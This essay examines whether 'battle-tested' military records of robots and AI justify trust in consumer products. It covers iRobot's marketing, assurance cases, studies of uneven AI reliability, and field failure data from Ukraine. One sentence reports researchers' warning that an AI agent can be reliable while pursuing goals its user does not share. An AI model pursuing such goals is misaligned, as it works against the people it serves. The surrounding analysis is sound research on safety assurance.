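# Whether a military reliability record can justify trust in consumer AI, and how safety assurance transfers between domains

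## The argument and the terms needed to judge it

Safety assurance is the work of showing, with evidence and argument, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. Engineers who build trains, aircraft, cars and medical devices have done this for decades, and they have repeatedly had to ask how much a product's good record in one setting still counts when the product is sold in another. The source domain is the setting where the product earned its record, and the target domain is the new setting where people are now asked to trust it.

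For robots and artificial intelligence (AI), the source domain is sometimes war and the target domain the home. The argument for trust is roughly that if a system works in combat, where a failure can kill, a family can surely trust it at home, where a failure does only minor damage. Sellers shorten this to "battle-tested" or "trusted by the military". Armies treat equipment roughly, so surviving military use is some evidence in a system's favour. But nobody can check the argument in this form, because it doesn't specify what job the system did or what would have counted as a failure.

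### How sellers make the claim

The American company iRobot made both the PackBot, a tracked robot that soldiers used for reconnaissance and bomb disposal in Afghanistan and Iraq, and the Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner. Its IPO prospectus, *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2005), described the company's core technologies as "reusable building blocks" and gave its AWARE control software as the example. AWARE kept the Roomba from falling down stairs and let the PackBot navigate between waypoints and avoid obstacles. The company told investors that this reuse lowered the time, cost and risk of developing a product. It also wrote that it wanted its brand to communicate "innovation, reliability, safety and value". It takes a further step to conclude from the shared software that the PackBot's service in Iraq shows the Roomba to be safe, and a reader who runs these statements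 together could easily miss that step.

iRobot's executives did not always take that step. When the company launched the Roomba at $199.95, iRobot (2002) advertised "advanced navigation technology" and mentioned the U.S. military only in a list of past customers at the end of the press release. For experience in product safety, chief executive Colin Angle pointed to the company's work with Hasbro, the toy maker. The military link grew with retelling. In an interview that the2014news (2014) carried, Angle said that building robots to clear minefields for the Pentagon had given the company the algorithms that the Roomba uses. In *Roomba’s Military Roots*, an undated promotional article, the vacuum cleaner has become "effectively a direct descendant" of battlefield machines, with algorithms from PackBots that crept through caves and rubble. These two accounts name different military robots,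 so anyone who wants to lean on the record must first ask whose record it is. Dates matter too. The prospectus puts the sale of more than 200 PackBots to the U.S. military in the three years before September 2005, so when iRobot launched the first Roomba in September 2002, most of that service still lay ahead.

Phrases like "combat-proven" and "battle-tested" are used mostly in the arms trade. According to Shephard Media's *iRobot Delivers 2,000th PackBot Robot*, the company announced the delivery by referring to "combat-proven robots in the hands of soldiers". The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, reports that Israeli startups want to export AI weapons as "battle-tested". In both cases the likely buyer is another armed force or a police service, so the source and target domains are at least related.

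The argument is a bigger stretch when the buyer is a motorist. TWICE reported that at the CES 2019 electronics show, Foresight promoted a camera system for cars that drew on "decades of field-proven security technology". The company said it had designed the system to detect nearly every obstacle, in any weather, with almost no false alarms. The technology's security background had already been mistaken for a military one. A year earlier, an interviewer for just-auto told a Foresight executive that he understood the technology to come from the Israeli military. "Not exactly," the executive replied, explaining that it came from the company's main shareholder, a firm in border and airport security.

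The iRobot link has weakened since. The company sold its military division in 2016, according to SlashGear's *10 Military Robots From The Company Behind The Roomba*, and The Robot Report has since covered iRobot's bankruptcy and the plan for a Chinese creditor to take it over. Other firms still serve both markets. Foundation Future Industries, for example, builds humanoid robots for commercial and military customers and has tested them in Ukraine, according to Politis' *Humanoid Combat Robots Could Deploy as Soon as 2027*.

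### Reliability, safety and trust

Reliability is the probability that a system does its specified job for a stated time under stated conditions. The number is meaningless without the conditions, since a robot vacuum that almost always finishes a room with bare boards may get stuck every day on a deep rug. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, hold that a reliability claim is valid only with a definition of failure, a description of the conditions of use, and documented evidence. They add that the evidence may no longer apply after a change to the system, even one as small as a new prompt or software tool.

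Safety is freedom from unacceptable risk of harm. A system can have either safety or reliability without the other. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, give the example of a train that fails and comes to a halt, so the passengers are late but nobody is hurt. This is not a harmful failure, which is a failure that hurts a person or damages something.

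Less intuitively, a system can do what its designers specified and still kill people. Bloomfield and Rushby observe that many recent disasters arose from unforeseen interactions among components that met their requirements, sometimes triggered by a component fault. They count the crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX among these disasters. In those crashes, a flight-control program called MCAS acted on false readings from a sensor and pushed the aircraft's nose down. The program did what it was specified to do, but its requirements were wrong, so measuring how reliably it met them would not have exposed the danger.

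Trust is different again, since it is an attitude people hold and may have little to do with how well a system works. Pan and colleagues cite a report that Deloitte Australia prepared for the government, which contained references to nonexistent works and a fabricated court quotation, all apparently generated by AI. Somebody had trusted a tool to supply sources when it could not do so reliably. We cannot calculate a failure rate from this case because nobody has published how many times the same tool got its references right. Pan and colleagues decline to calculate rates from such incidents for the same reason.

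People also trust someone or something with a particular task. I may trust a dentist with my teeth but not with my car. The phrase "trusted by the military" leaves out the task and is vague about who or what is trusted. In the PackBot's case, soldiers trusted the robot, in the hands of a trained operator, to look into dangerous places and deal with bombs. According to *Test for iRobot*, a press article from the years when iRobot sold both the PackBot and the Roomba, soldiers guided the military robots by remote control, while the home robots used dozens of sensors to find their own way. If so, the soldiers' trust rested partly on a trained operator, whom the Roomba's owner does not get.

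### Four dimensions of reliability

A single probability can leave out much of how a system behaves. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) surveyed practice in aviation, nuclear power, car making and process control, and split reliability into four dimensions. They applied these to AI agents, language models that can act by browsing the web, running code or changing records.

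Consistency means getting the same result each time a task is repeated. The researchers ran each task five times and scored the outcomes as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of successes. Five successes score 1, and so do five failures, because the user knows what to expect in both cases. Three successes out of five score 0.04. Robustness means staying accurate when conditions change, such as when a user rewords an instruction or a software tool times out. The researchers scored it by comparing accuracy under the changed conditions with ordinary accuracy. Predictability means that the agent's stated confidence matches its actual success.

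The remaining dimension is safety, which Rabanser and colleagues define more narrowly than the definition above, as limited severity when something goes wrong in operation. Their safety score is 1 minus the product of the probability that the agent breaks a rule and the average severity of the breach. They rightly keep this score out of the overall reliability figure, which averages the other three dimensions, because an agent that breaks a rule in one task out of a hundred, each time with the worst possible severity, still scores 0.99. They also warn that an agent can be consistent, robust and well calibrated while pursuing goals that its user does not share.

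The team tested 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on general research tasks and on simulated customer service for an airline. Over those 24 months, accuracy rose a great deal but overall reliability rose only a little, with a moderate gain in customer service and almost none on the research tasks. Some aspects of reliability improved more than others. Newer models judged their own confidence better and broke fewer rules, but smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because a larger model has more ways of going about a task. The evidence is narrow, since the customer-service test used only 26 tasks and another language model judged the rule-breaking. It still shows that capability can improve a good deal without a matching gain in reliability, so a seller's account of what a system managed to do in combat, which describes capability, doesn't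 establish that the system is reliable.

### Why "military AI" and "consumer AI" are too broad to judge

*Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) lists the kinds of system that the phrase "military AI" covers. Some sift satellite images and intercepted messages or nominate targets. Others steer a weapon over the last stretch of its flight, coordinate a swarm, or handle logistics and office work. Wood, Robbins and colleagues argue that a criticism of one kind of system will often fail to apply to another. The same must be true of praise, so a good record in forecasting demand for spare parts is no evidence that a drone is reliable.

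An army's adoption of a particular product also does not show that the product is reliable. Wood and colleagues note that Clearview AI, which says it has compiled 10 billion face images for its recognition system, offered its services to Ukraine although the system's overall reliability remains unclear.

"Consumer AI" is also a broad term. It covers the Roomba, the chatbot that misinformed an Air Canada customer about bereavement fares (a case Pan and colleagues cite), and ElliQ, a device that The Robot Report describes as coaching older people on their health. The consequences of a mistake could range from a chipped vase to a neglected illness. The AI Now Institute, writing about weapons, says an assessment must address a specific use and context, and that holds for household products as well. One can reach a verdict only on a particular version of a particular system doing a specified job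 in a specified setting.

### An invented robot and a three-line assurance case

An invented example helps show what such a verdict needs. Suppose a company makes a tracked ground robot for an army, and the robot has completed 10,000 one-hour missions under supervision with no harmful failure. The company then sells the navigation software in 100,000 home robots, which each run for an hour a day, or 36.5 million hours a year in total. The imbalance between military and home robots is realistic. In the three years in which iRobot sold those 200-odd PackBots to the U.S. military, it also sold more than 1.2 million Roombas.

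The robot's exposure, meaning the amount of use over which a failure could have occurred, is 10,000 hours. "No harmful failure" rules out only failures that cause harm, so the robot could have got stuck in a ditch on a third of its missions and still have this record. The company has a safety record, but the example so far contains no information about reliability in the strict sense.

To turn the record into a reason for trust, the company needs an assurance case: a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. Engineers call it a safety case when it concerns safety alone. Bloomfield and Rushby describe assurance as justifying the claim that a system will not do certain kinds of harm, or will do so very rarely, with a number attached to "rarely", such as once in a million demands. Real cases can be very long, but the skeleton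 fits in three lines. For the army's robot it might read:

- Claim: with a trained soldier supervising it, the robot is acceptably safe on one-hour missions over the ground where the army uses it.
- Argument: if the robot often did harm on such missions, a long run of them would very probably include at least one harmful failure.
- Evidence: the army's log of 10,000 such missions, with no harmful failure in it.

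A full case would replace "acceptably" and "often" with numbers. Even in this rough form, most of the claim describes the setting (the soldier, the length of the mission, the ground). The equivalent claim for the home robot is that it is acceptably safe for an hour a day, with nobody watching, in houses with stairs, pets and small children. The log is still accurate, but it contains no data from houses, so the argument also needs a reason to believe that the software will do harm no more often in a house than it did in the field.

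## When success at a harder task supports trust in an easier one

We might expect the home robot to do no more harm than the army's because conditions in the field were harder than those in a house. Software that kept a robot out of trouble on broken ground and in blowing dust should also be able to handle a carpeted hallway. Engineers do reason this way, and sometimes they are right, but that depends on several premises that the slogan "battle-tested" leaves out.

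### The argument written out

1. The record is real. The product did its job in the source domain for the stated time, with few enough harmful failures to justify trusting it there.
2. The product now on sale is the same product, and people supervise it in the same way.
3. The source domain contains the target's situations. Whatever the product will meet in its new setting, it has already met, often enough for any trouble to show.
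4. The failures that matter in the target domain are failures that somebody counted in the source domain.
5. Lower stakes call for less evidence, so a record good enough for the source domain is at least good enough for the target.

If all five premises hold, the conclusion follows. Suppose the product were going to do serious harm at home. It would do so in a situation it had already met in the field (premise 3), and since neither the machine nor the people around it have changed (premise 2), it would have done similar harm there. Somebody would have counted that harm (premise 4) and put it in a record we have accepted as real (premise 1). Yet the record contains little or no such harm. Whether the amount is low enough depends on how much evidence we demand, and we need not demand more than the army did (premise 5).

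Premise 3, taken literally, is false for most products that move from war to the home. An army robot, for example, may never have encountered a stair gate or a glass coffee table. The seller answers that the product has coped with harder situations, which replaces premise 3 with a claim that is not in the list. Let f(d) be the probability of failure in a situation of difficulty d. If f never falls as d rises, then a low failure rate at one level of difficulty guarantees a rate at least as low at every easier level, including in situations the product has never encountered. The mathematics is sound, but the argument assumes that a single number d can describe how difficult a situation is for this product, and that the field is more difficult than the house on that scale.

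### A part that only has to survive

Mechanical toughness comes close to meeting these conditions. To extend the invented example, suppose the computers in the army's robot and the home robot are on identical sealed circuit boards. Suppose also that in the field the board has survived drop shocks of 100 times the acceleration of gravity, air at 55°C and months of fine dust, while the worst it will face at home is a tumble down a step at 30 times gravity, a room at 35°C and a little household dust. Shock, heat and dust can each be measured on a physical scale, and a solder joint that holds under a large load will nearly always hold under a smaller one of the same kind. Supervision doesn't affect whether the joint cracks. If a board had failed in the field, the robot would have stopped and a soldier would have noticed.

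Even here, the premises are only nearly true. The home robot runs every day for years, and thousands of small knocks can crack a joint that survived a few big ones. A kitchen also has steam and spilt juice, and resistance to dust doesn't establish resistance to moisture. A sensible engineer would check wear and moisture separately and accept the military evidence for the rest.

That evidence supports the modest claim that the board will keep working. It doesn't show whether the software running on the board will stop before hitting a sleeping cat. That is a question about behaviour, and nobody has a scale for the difficulty of behavioural tasks that is as good as degrees Celsius is for temperature.

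### Why the argument seems natural

People who can do a hard task can usually do an easier one. Someone who can do calculus, for example, can almost certainly add up a shopping bill. In laboratory experiments, Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, found that people reason the same way about AI, treating success at tasks people find difficult and failure at tasks people find easy as highly informative about a system's overall ability. This can mislead them, since a system that succeeds at a hard task may fail at an easy one, and a system that fails at something trivial may still be good at the job its buyer has in mind. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) reports that participants expected an AI agent's different abilities to be correlated, even after seeing evidence to the contrary.

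Soh, Xie and colleagues (2019), in *Multi-Task Trust Transfer for Human-Robot Interaction*, looked for this kind of inference in people watching robots. They recruited 32 people, with an average age of 24. One setting used a real household robot that picked up objects and moved around a mock apartment, and the other used a simulated self-driving car that parked and merged in virtual reality. Participants sorted the tasks by type and difficulty, then rated how much they trusted the machine to do three of them on a 7-point scale. They rated their trust again after watching the machine succeed at two tasks or fail at two.

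Trust transferred most readily between similar tasks. In the household setting, people's trust in a task they had just watched differed from their trust in other tasks by only 0.28 points when the tasks were of the same type, but by 1.78 points when they were not. People who had seen the machine succeed at a hard task also trusted it with easier ones, but success at an easy task did much less for their trust in harder ones. In the driving setting, the gap in trust between the watched task and another averaged 1.25 points when the other task was easier and 2.43 when it was harder. Soh and colleagues claim the same pattern for the household tasks, but their averages (2.0 for easier tasks, 0.5 for harder) show the opposite and appear to have been swapped. After failures, distrust seemed to spread more readily to harder tasks, but that result was not statistically significant.

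The group was small and the tasks had low stakes. More importantly, the researchers had programmed every success and failure in advance, so the experiment measured what people infer from a demonstration, not whether they were right. The participants were more careful than sellers of "battle-tested" products in one respect. After seeing the robot pick up a bottle, they gained more trust in its ability to pick up a can than in its ability to find the door.

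There is some evidence on whether such inferences are correct for language models. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) collected 18,972 examples of people generalising from one answer to another, across 79 tasks that ranged from academic subjects to reasoning puzzles. For each example, a person estimated how likely a model was to answer a question correctly, saw how a model had answered a different question, and could then revise the estimate. Most random pairs of questions prompted no revision, so the researchers steered the survey towards pairs that did prompt one. They then trained a small language model to predict these revisions.

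With this predictor they scored eight models on how well people could tell where to use them. Let y be 1 if a model answers correctly and 0 if it doesn't, and let b, between 0 and 1, be a person's belief that it will. The score for one answer is

yb + α(1 − y)(1 − b),

so a model earns credit when people expect its right answers and doubt its wrong ones. The weight α sets how much the wrong answers matter. It corresponds to a user who relies on the model only when their confidence is at least α/(1 + α), which is 50% when α is 1 and 99% when α is 99.

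On average scores rescaled to run from 0 to 1, GPT-4 came first for the 50% user, with 0.569 against 0.466 for Alpaca, a much smaller model. For the 99% user, GPT-4 came last, with 0.379 against Alpaca's 0.392. GPT-4 could answer more questions, but people also expected too much of it, which greatly lowers the score for the cautious 99% user. GPT-4 trailed Alpaca only slightly, and Vafa and colleagues used predicted beliefs rather than observing people use the models. The models are also old now.

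The mechanism does not depend on the models' age, though. Vafa and colleagues illustrate it with two imaginary models, one that can do only arithmetic and another that can also do multivariable calculus but not the simpler single-variable kind. The more capable model is right wherever the other is right. But a user who sees it handle multivariable calculus will conclude that it is good at mathematics, give it single-variable problems too, and end up with a larger share of wrong answers than the user of the weaker model, who sticks to arithmetic.

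### Is "harder" a single scale for AI?

That imaginary model would matter little if the order of difficulty were the same for real systems as for people. *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, *Nature*, 2024) compared the two orders for 32 language models from the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families, released between 2020 and 2023. The test items were additions, anagrams, questions about cities, science questions and text-editing tasks. Each had a difficulty score from 0 to 100, based on human judges' estimates of how many people in a hundred would fail it.

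On average, the models made more mistakes as items got harder for people. But there was no difficulty level, however low, at which users could count on a model not to fail. The best exception was GPT-4 on science questions, where it was almost perfect up to medium difficulty. No LLaMA model reached 60% correct even at the simplest level. Making models larger and training them to follow instructions mostly improved results on harder items, while errors on easy ones persisted.

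These results are now old, and Zhou and colleagues did not include models that reason at length before answering, but the results still expose a gap in the argument. A person who could solve the hardest of these items would rarely make mistakes on the easiest, but the models regularly did. They still did better on easy items than on hard ones, on average. That offers some reassurance to a user who can tolerate errors, but a safety case needs something much closer to certainty.

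Later studies have found the same weakness in newer models. In *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025), researchers removed the faulty and ambiguous questions from a set of simple benchmarks. Almost every leading model of the time still made mistakes on almost every benchmark, although developers were already testing such models on PhD-level questions.

Average scores can also hide items that people find easy and models find hard. Tuck and Verma (2025), in *Orthographic Constraint Satisfaction and Human Difficulty Alignment in Large Language Models*, gave models 58 word puzzles from the *New York Times*, in which a player makes as many words as possible from seven letters. For each puzzle, they had the success rates of 10,000 human players. About 91% of players found "data" when it was among the answers, but the models missed it 94% of the time. The results for "papa"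 and "ammo" were similar. The models can certainly produce these words, and none of them ever used a forbidden letter. Tuck and Verma suggest that the unusual letter patterns make such words improbable to a model given only the letters, but they did not test this. The miss rates also pool 39 model set-ups, 30 of which were versions of Qwen3, a family of fairly small open models, so they understate how well the stronger models did.

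The strongest AI models of mid-2026 fail at some visual tasks that people find easy. *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) tested six of them on 85 visual puzzles, such as counting the separate regions or tangled loops in a picture. Three people averaged 96.1%. The best model, GPT-5.5, scored 10.6%, and Claude Fable 5, which does very well in tests of reasoning and coding, scored 3.5%. None of the models ever counted the tangled loops correctly, though the people did so every time. The test is small, with five puzzles of each kind, and newer models may do better, but the gap is too wide to be explained by luck. Anyone who inferred from Fable 5's skill at coding that it could count loops would have been wrong.

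Tidying a house, for example, is easy for a teenager but difficult for a robot. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cites Stanford's 2026 AI Index, which puts robots' success rate on real household tasks at only 12%, while scores on software tasks have risen sharply.

Perhaps a scale based on what the model itself finds hard would work better than one based on what humans find hard. *Wrong and More Confident* (Akimitsu, 2026) has evidence on this from 38 models and 60 graduate-level economics problems. Each model rated the problems for difficulty, separately from solving them. It then answered each problem with and without an added passage that looked relevant but wasn't.

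| Problems, by the model's own rating | Correct without the passage | Correct with the passage |
|---|---|---|
| Easiest quarter | 66.6% | 49.0% |
| Second quarter | 67.7% | 53.4% |
| Third quarter | 59.4% | 49.1% |
| Hardest quarter | 38.1% | 32.0% |

The models could identify the hardest problems, but their ratings of the rest were of little use even without the extra passage. With the passage, the models did worse on the "easiest" quarter of problems than on the next-easiest quarter. The pattern is partly arithmetical, because the hardest quarter includes many problems that a model never solved anyway, and its score on those cannot fall. When Akimitsu excluded the problems that each model rarely solved, the link between rated difficulty and damage was no longer statistically significant. The paper is also a single-author preprint. Still, the models' difficulty ratings look like a poor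 basis for a safety argument, because a change that should have made no difference eliminated more than a quarter of their correct answers on the problems they had rated easiest.

Researchers have begun to call this pattern "jagged" intelligence. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) describes how a system can be very good on average and still be hard to use, because its reliability varies from one question to the next in ways users cannot easily infer.

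### Have newer models narrowed the gap?

In the word puzzles, GPT-5-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 came closer to the human order of difficulty than most of the open models. Their correlations with the human order, where 1 is an exact match, were 0.41 and 0.42, against 0.28 to 0.30 for the standard Qwen3 models. They also found many more of the words. Stronger models seem to cope better with rewording too. *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (2025) includes a test of instructions about the number of words in an answer. GPT-5 scored 96.0% on the ordinary measure and 88.0% on a stricter one that included reworded versions of the prompt, while Qwen3-32B fell from 83.1% to 40.0%.

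The best evidence for a usable scale of difficulty comes from task length, measured by how long a task takes a person. *Cognitive Dark Matter* (2026) reports that the length of task a model completes half the time grew 240-fold, from 4 minutes for GPT-4 to 16 hours for Anthropic's Mythos. The length completed 80% of the time stayed at about a fifth of that, so it must have grown about as fast. Models therefore became more reliable at shorter tasks as they began to complete longer ones, and on this scale success at a harder task is evidence about easier ones. But an 80% success rate is far below what a safety case would need, and *Cognitive Dark Matter* treats the unchanged ratio as a warning that long tasks may remain unreliable.

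Other results suggest that as models improve, their remaining failures can become harder to foresee. Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, trained simple classifiers to predict whether a model would succeed from its internal activity just before it answered. They used competition problems that also had difficulty ratings based on school students' results. When they set the model, GPT-OSS-20B, to reason for longer, its success rate over several mathematics tests rose from 86.6% to 92.0%, but the correlation between the difficulty predicted for the model and the students' difficulty fell from about 0.65 to about 0.45. Some of that fall may come from having fewer failures left to predict, and the study covers only small open models. If the result holds more widely, a user's sense of what is easy becomes a worse guide to a model's mistakes as those mistakes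 become rarer. Longer reasoning did not clearly protect models from distraction in Akimitsu's economics test either. Models that reason by default were much more accurate than those with no reasoning mode, but the irrelevant passage lowered their accuracy by 11.4 percentage points, compared with 13.9 for the others, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

Nearly all of this evidence concerns language models, and the software that steers a tracked robot may be very different. The evidence still shows that the company cannot appeal to a general rule that a system that copes with hard tasks will cope with easy ones, though it doesn't show that the home robot will fall down the stairs. To use success in the harder field conditions as assurance about the stairs, the company would have to name the ability in question, such as detecting a drop in front of the wheels, and a scale of difficulty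 for it, such as the depth of the drop or the darkness of the room. It would also need test results showing that failures become rarer towards the easy end of that scale, and measurements placing the house at that end.

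## Checking the military record

Those tests help only if the military record is real, which was the first premise of the argument. A seller who says "trusted by the military" may mean that an army bought the product, that the product passed a security review, that soldiers used it in the field, or that somebody measured how often it failed. Only a measurement of failures is direct evidence of reliability.

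### Bought, cleared, used or measured

A purchase shows only that an army expected a product to be useful, or was willing to pay to find out. Ukrainian soldiers now use large numbers of unmanned ground vehicles (UGVs), robots that mostly carry supplies to the front and wounded people away from it. In interviews for Euromaidan Press' *As UGV adoption soars, Ukraine must write the playbook* (2026), soldiers harshly criticized foreign-made models, which one called "highly expensive, utterly useless". Their complaints included a robot whose safety cut-off switch tripped when it drove, antennas that shook loose, and radio controls that failed when a friendly drone flew past. Units modify nearly every robot before they use it, so even a good record may be partly due to those modifications.

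Security clearance is evidence that a system can resist attack, not that it works reliably. A robot could withstand every cyberattack and still drive into a ditch. *War Department Issues Cyber Developmental Test & Evaluation Manual* (Jamison, 2026) reports that in March 2026 the Pentagon issued procedures for cyber testing during the development of all its systems. In such tests, evaluators look for ways an attacker could break into a system or disrupt it.

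Use in the field is stronger evidence. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Robots at work* (2026) reports about 112,000 supply and evacuation missions by ground robots between January and early September 2026. The monthly total rose from 7,511 in January to 25,143 in August. The figures come from DELTA, the software that Ukrainian forces use to manage the battlefield. Soldiers would be unlikely to keep sending robots that never arrived, so this growth is some evidence that the robots often get through. But the ministry doesn't report how many missions failed or how many robots were lost, so nobody can calculate a failure rate from its figures. Part of the growth also comes from new users. *Ukraine's Ground Robots and the Economics of Survival* (Bidochko, 2026) reports that the number of units with ground robots rose from 117 to 230 between January and May.

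Measuring reliability requires counting every failure over a known period of use. Militaries run large formal tests. In early 2024, DOT&E, the Pentagon's office for operational testing, finished a multi-year test programme for the F-35 fighter, and its director gave the results to Congress's defence committees to inform the decision on full-rate production. A seller with such a report can show it to a buyer.

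### Carlson and Murphy's measurements

The best public measurements of ground robots are old. Carlson and Murphy (2003), in *Reliability analysis of mobile robots*, recorded the failures of 13 robots, from three manufacturers, over two years. They used two standard measures. Mean time between failures (MTBF) is the total working time divided by the number of failures, and it came to 8 hours. Availability is the share of time in which a robot is fit for use:

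availability = MTBF / (MTBF + mean downtime).

Availability came to less than 50%, so on average a robot spent more time out of service than in it.

If failures come at a constant rate, the chance of completing a mission of t hours without one is e^(−t/MTBF). With an MTBF of 8 hours, the chance is 88% for a one-hour mission and 61% for a four-hour one. At that rate, the hypothetical army robot would have broken down about 1,250 times during its 10,000 harmless missions.

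Carlson, Murphy and Nelson (2004) extended the data to 15 robots and three years in *Follow-up analysis of mobile robot failures*. MTBF rose to 24 hours and availability to 54%. But the time between failures varied so much that they warned against using these averages to predict future failures. The percentages above are therefore only rough illustrations.

*How UGVs physically fail in the field* (Carlson and Murphy, 2005) combines ten studies of 15 robot models in military use or urban search and rescue. Eight of the studies were field tests by an evaluation office at Fort Leonard Wood, a US Army base. The mean time between failures in the field was between 6 and 20 hours. In one study, testers recorded 35 failures in 32 days. The main cause differed between studies. In one, half the failures were in the effectors, the parts with which a robot moves or handles things, while in another 54%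 were in the control system. Several models had also been built for too narrow a range of conditions, so military robots are not necessarily rugged.

Carlson (2004) points out in *Analysis of How Mobile Robots Fail in the Field* that the range of 6 to 20 hours depends partly on what the researchers counted as a failure. In two of the studies she examined, crews could repair two-thirds of the failures in the field. In another, 94% of failures stopped the robot's task until somebody repaired it. Counting five-minute repairs as failures can change the result a good deal, and the distinction matters more to an owner without a mechanic. The National Academies' *Technology Development for Army Unmanned Ground Vehicles* (2002) found that unmanned systems of the time needed many more repair technicians than manned ones.

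Some figures from the period are not clearly defined. *Ground Drones Falling Apart* (2003), a news item based on *National Defense* magazine, reports an "80 percent failure rate" for a 30-pound robot then in development, but does not specify whether 80% of robots, missions or trial days failed. Its description of the trials is more useful. It reports that cold, rain and vibration all stopped the robots, and that crews had to change the batteries every hour and a half.

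These results are more than 20 years old, so they are weak evidence about a robot built in 2026. But they come from the years when American soldiers were taking PackBots into Afghanistan and Iraq, and they show that soldiers may use a robot in war even if it is unreliable.

A later account from Afghanistan is less systematic because it is one operator's recollection, but it describes the kind of service behind the phrase "combat-proven robots". In the Modern War Institute's *Networked for War*, Jorge Rivero, a retired US Marine and bomb-disposal technician, describes his 2013 deployment, when he drove a Talon, a competitor of the PackBot, every day. His team's missions failed most often because the robot lost its connection to the operator, and the team leader then had to walk up to the bomb and disarm it by hand. Teams routinely shipped broken Talons and PackBots back to their makers in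 Massachusetts.

### Figures from Ukraine

The war in Ukraine has produced far more use than Carlson and Murphy could study, but few measurements as careful as theirs. One of the most detailed public accounts, *I Fought in Ukraine and Here’s Why FPV Drones Kind of Suck* (Jajcay, 2025), covers a single drone team. Jajcay, a former Slovak army officer, volunteered in the Donbas for six months in 2024 and 2025. His team flew first-person-view (FPV) drones, small quadcopters that a pilot wearing video goggles steers into a target, where they explode. He kept statistics on the results.

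| Result | Share of the team's sorties |
|---|---|
| Hit the intended target and exploded | 43% |
| Hit the target but did not explode | about 10% |
| Came down because of enemy jamming | 31% |
| Failed because of interference from another drone | at least 3% |
| Came down because of unannounced jamming by their own side | about 3% |

If these categories don't overlap, they leave about a tenth of sorties for everything else, such as dead batteries, crashes into trees and misses.

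The right success rate depends on the question. If missions the team declined because of weather, technical problems or jamming count as failures, success falls to between 20% and 30%. For a buyer at home, where nobody is jamming the signal, the 43% is too low. Excluding the sorties lost to jamming, about 65% succeeded. The warheads were less reliable than the 10% of sorties in which they failed to explode suggests, because only about 53% of sorties reached the target, and nearly one in five of those had a warhead that failed. About a quarter of the drones also had a fault that prevented take-off, but crews usually found these faults while preparing to launch, so the faulty drones are probably missing from the table.

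Most of the sorties were against targets that another weapon had already hit, so the 43% doesn't measure success at the precise strikes FPV drones are famous for. The equipment has also changed. *Drones in Modern Warfare (2024-2026)* (Molloy, 2026), an Australian Army study based on 38 interviews, describes a shift from analogue to digital video links and to a much wider range of radio frequencies, so a record from 2024 may describe a drone that units no longer fly.

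For longer-range attacks, Militarnyi's *Around 10% of Strike Drones Reach Targets After Penetrating Russian Air Defenses* cites RUSI, a British defence institute that interviewed Ukrainian officers. RUSI estimates that about 10% of drones sent against well-defended targets reach them. This figure mainly reflects Russian air defence, so it should not be read as a 90% fault rate.

Losses of ground robots are also high, but the sources rarely separate faults from enemy action. Supply robots near the city of Pokrovsk survived an average of two sorties, according to The Insider's *Robots in arms* (2026), which doesn't explain where the figure comes from. Bidochko cites a brigade that was losing two to five robots a day. Her source is the head of Tencore, which makes such robots and so has some interest in the demand for replacements. Attack drones and mines destroy many of the robots, but lost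 connections and difficult ground also end missions. Robots that did well on test ranges often first meet their hardest terrain in combat.

Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine wants robots doing 100% of frontline logistics* (2026) reports that an adviser to Ukraine's defence ministry considers connectivity, rather than hardware, the main limit on ground robots. People steer nearly all of these robots remotely, so the record provides evidence mostly about radio links and crews, and little about navigation software.

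The Lowy Institute's *Ukraine ground robots are increasingly going offensive* reports that one unit used a single Termit, a tracked supply robot, for 18 sorties in a month, with 88.5 hours on the move. That is several times the MTBF that Carlson and Murphy found, but it is a total, not an average time between failures. The Termit may have broken down repeatedly in those hours and gone back to work after each repair.

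### Why an army may choose unreliable machines

An army may have good reason to keep using robots it expects to lose within days. Bidochko describes a wounded Ukrainian soldier who was trapped near Russian positions for 33 days. His side lost six robots trying to reach him, and the seventh brought him back alive. One success in seven attempts is very poor reliability, but the alternative was to send people across the same ground repeatedly, under the same drones.

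The choice can be written as a comparison of expected losses. Let c be the price of a robot, p the chance of losing it on a trip, q the chance that a soldier making the trip would die, and V the amount the army would pay to prevent one death. If the robot can do the job, it is the better choice whenever

pc < qV.

The Insider gives a crude minimum for V. Ukraine pays about $340,000 in compensation for each soldier killed, enough to buy and deploy around 35 robots. If V is 35c, sending a robot that is certain to be lost after delivering its load is cheaper than sending a soldier once the soldier's risk of death exceeds 1 in 35, or about 3%. If the army loses six robots for each success, as in the rescue, the threshold is about 17%. A life is worth far more than the compensation, so the real thresholds are much lower.

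The same reasoning affects design. More armour would help a robot survive, but it adds weight, heat and cost, and Ukraine has mostly preferred light machines that it can replace quickly. According to Molloy, its forces used up an average of more than 200,000 drones a month in 2025. At that rate, an army may reasonably choose cheaper, lower-quality drones so that it can have more of them.

Armies don't always choose well when to send a robot, and the decision can depend on price and paperwork as much as on how well the robot works. Jajcay thinks his commanders used FPV drones too freely because they weren't paying for them. A sortie cost about $500 in materials, while a mortar shell that could often do the same job cost less than $100. The Insider reports the opposite problem on the Russian side, where commanders are so afraid of losing expensive robots that they find it easier to risk a soldier.

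High stakes don't imply high reliability. An army may send a poor machine into danger because the alternative is to send a person, so the seller is wrong to assume that an army would never rely on one where lives are at risk. This applies to machines that take a person's place in danger. When an aircraft carries a pilot, the army has every reason to want it to be reliable. A robot vacuum cleaner usually replaces a broom, and sweeping carries little risk, so a household doesn't have the army's reason to accept a poor machine.

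### What the record leaves out

Ukrainian units earn points for documented missions and can exchange them for equipment. According to The Insider, a unit must show that it completed a mission to claim the points. Units therefore have good reason to document every success, but much less reason to document failures, such as a robot getting stuck. The scheme may well be good for the army, but a safety engineer also needs records of the failures.

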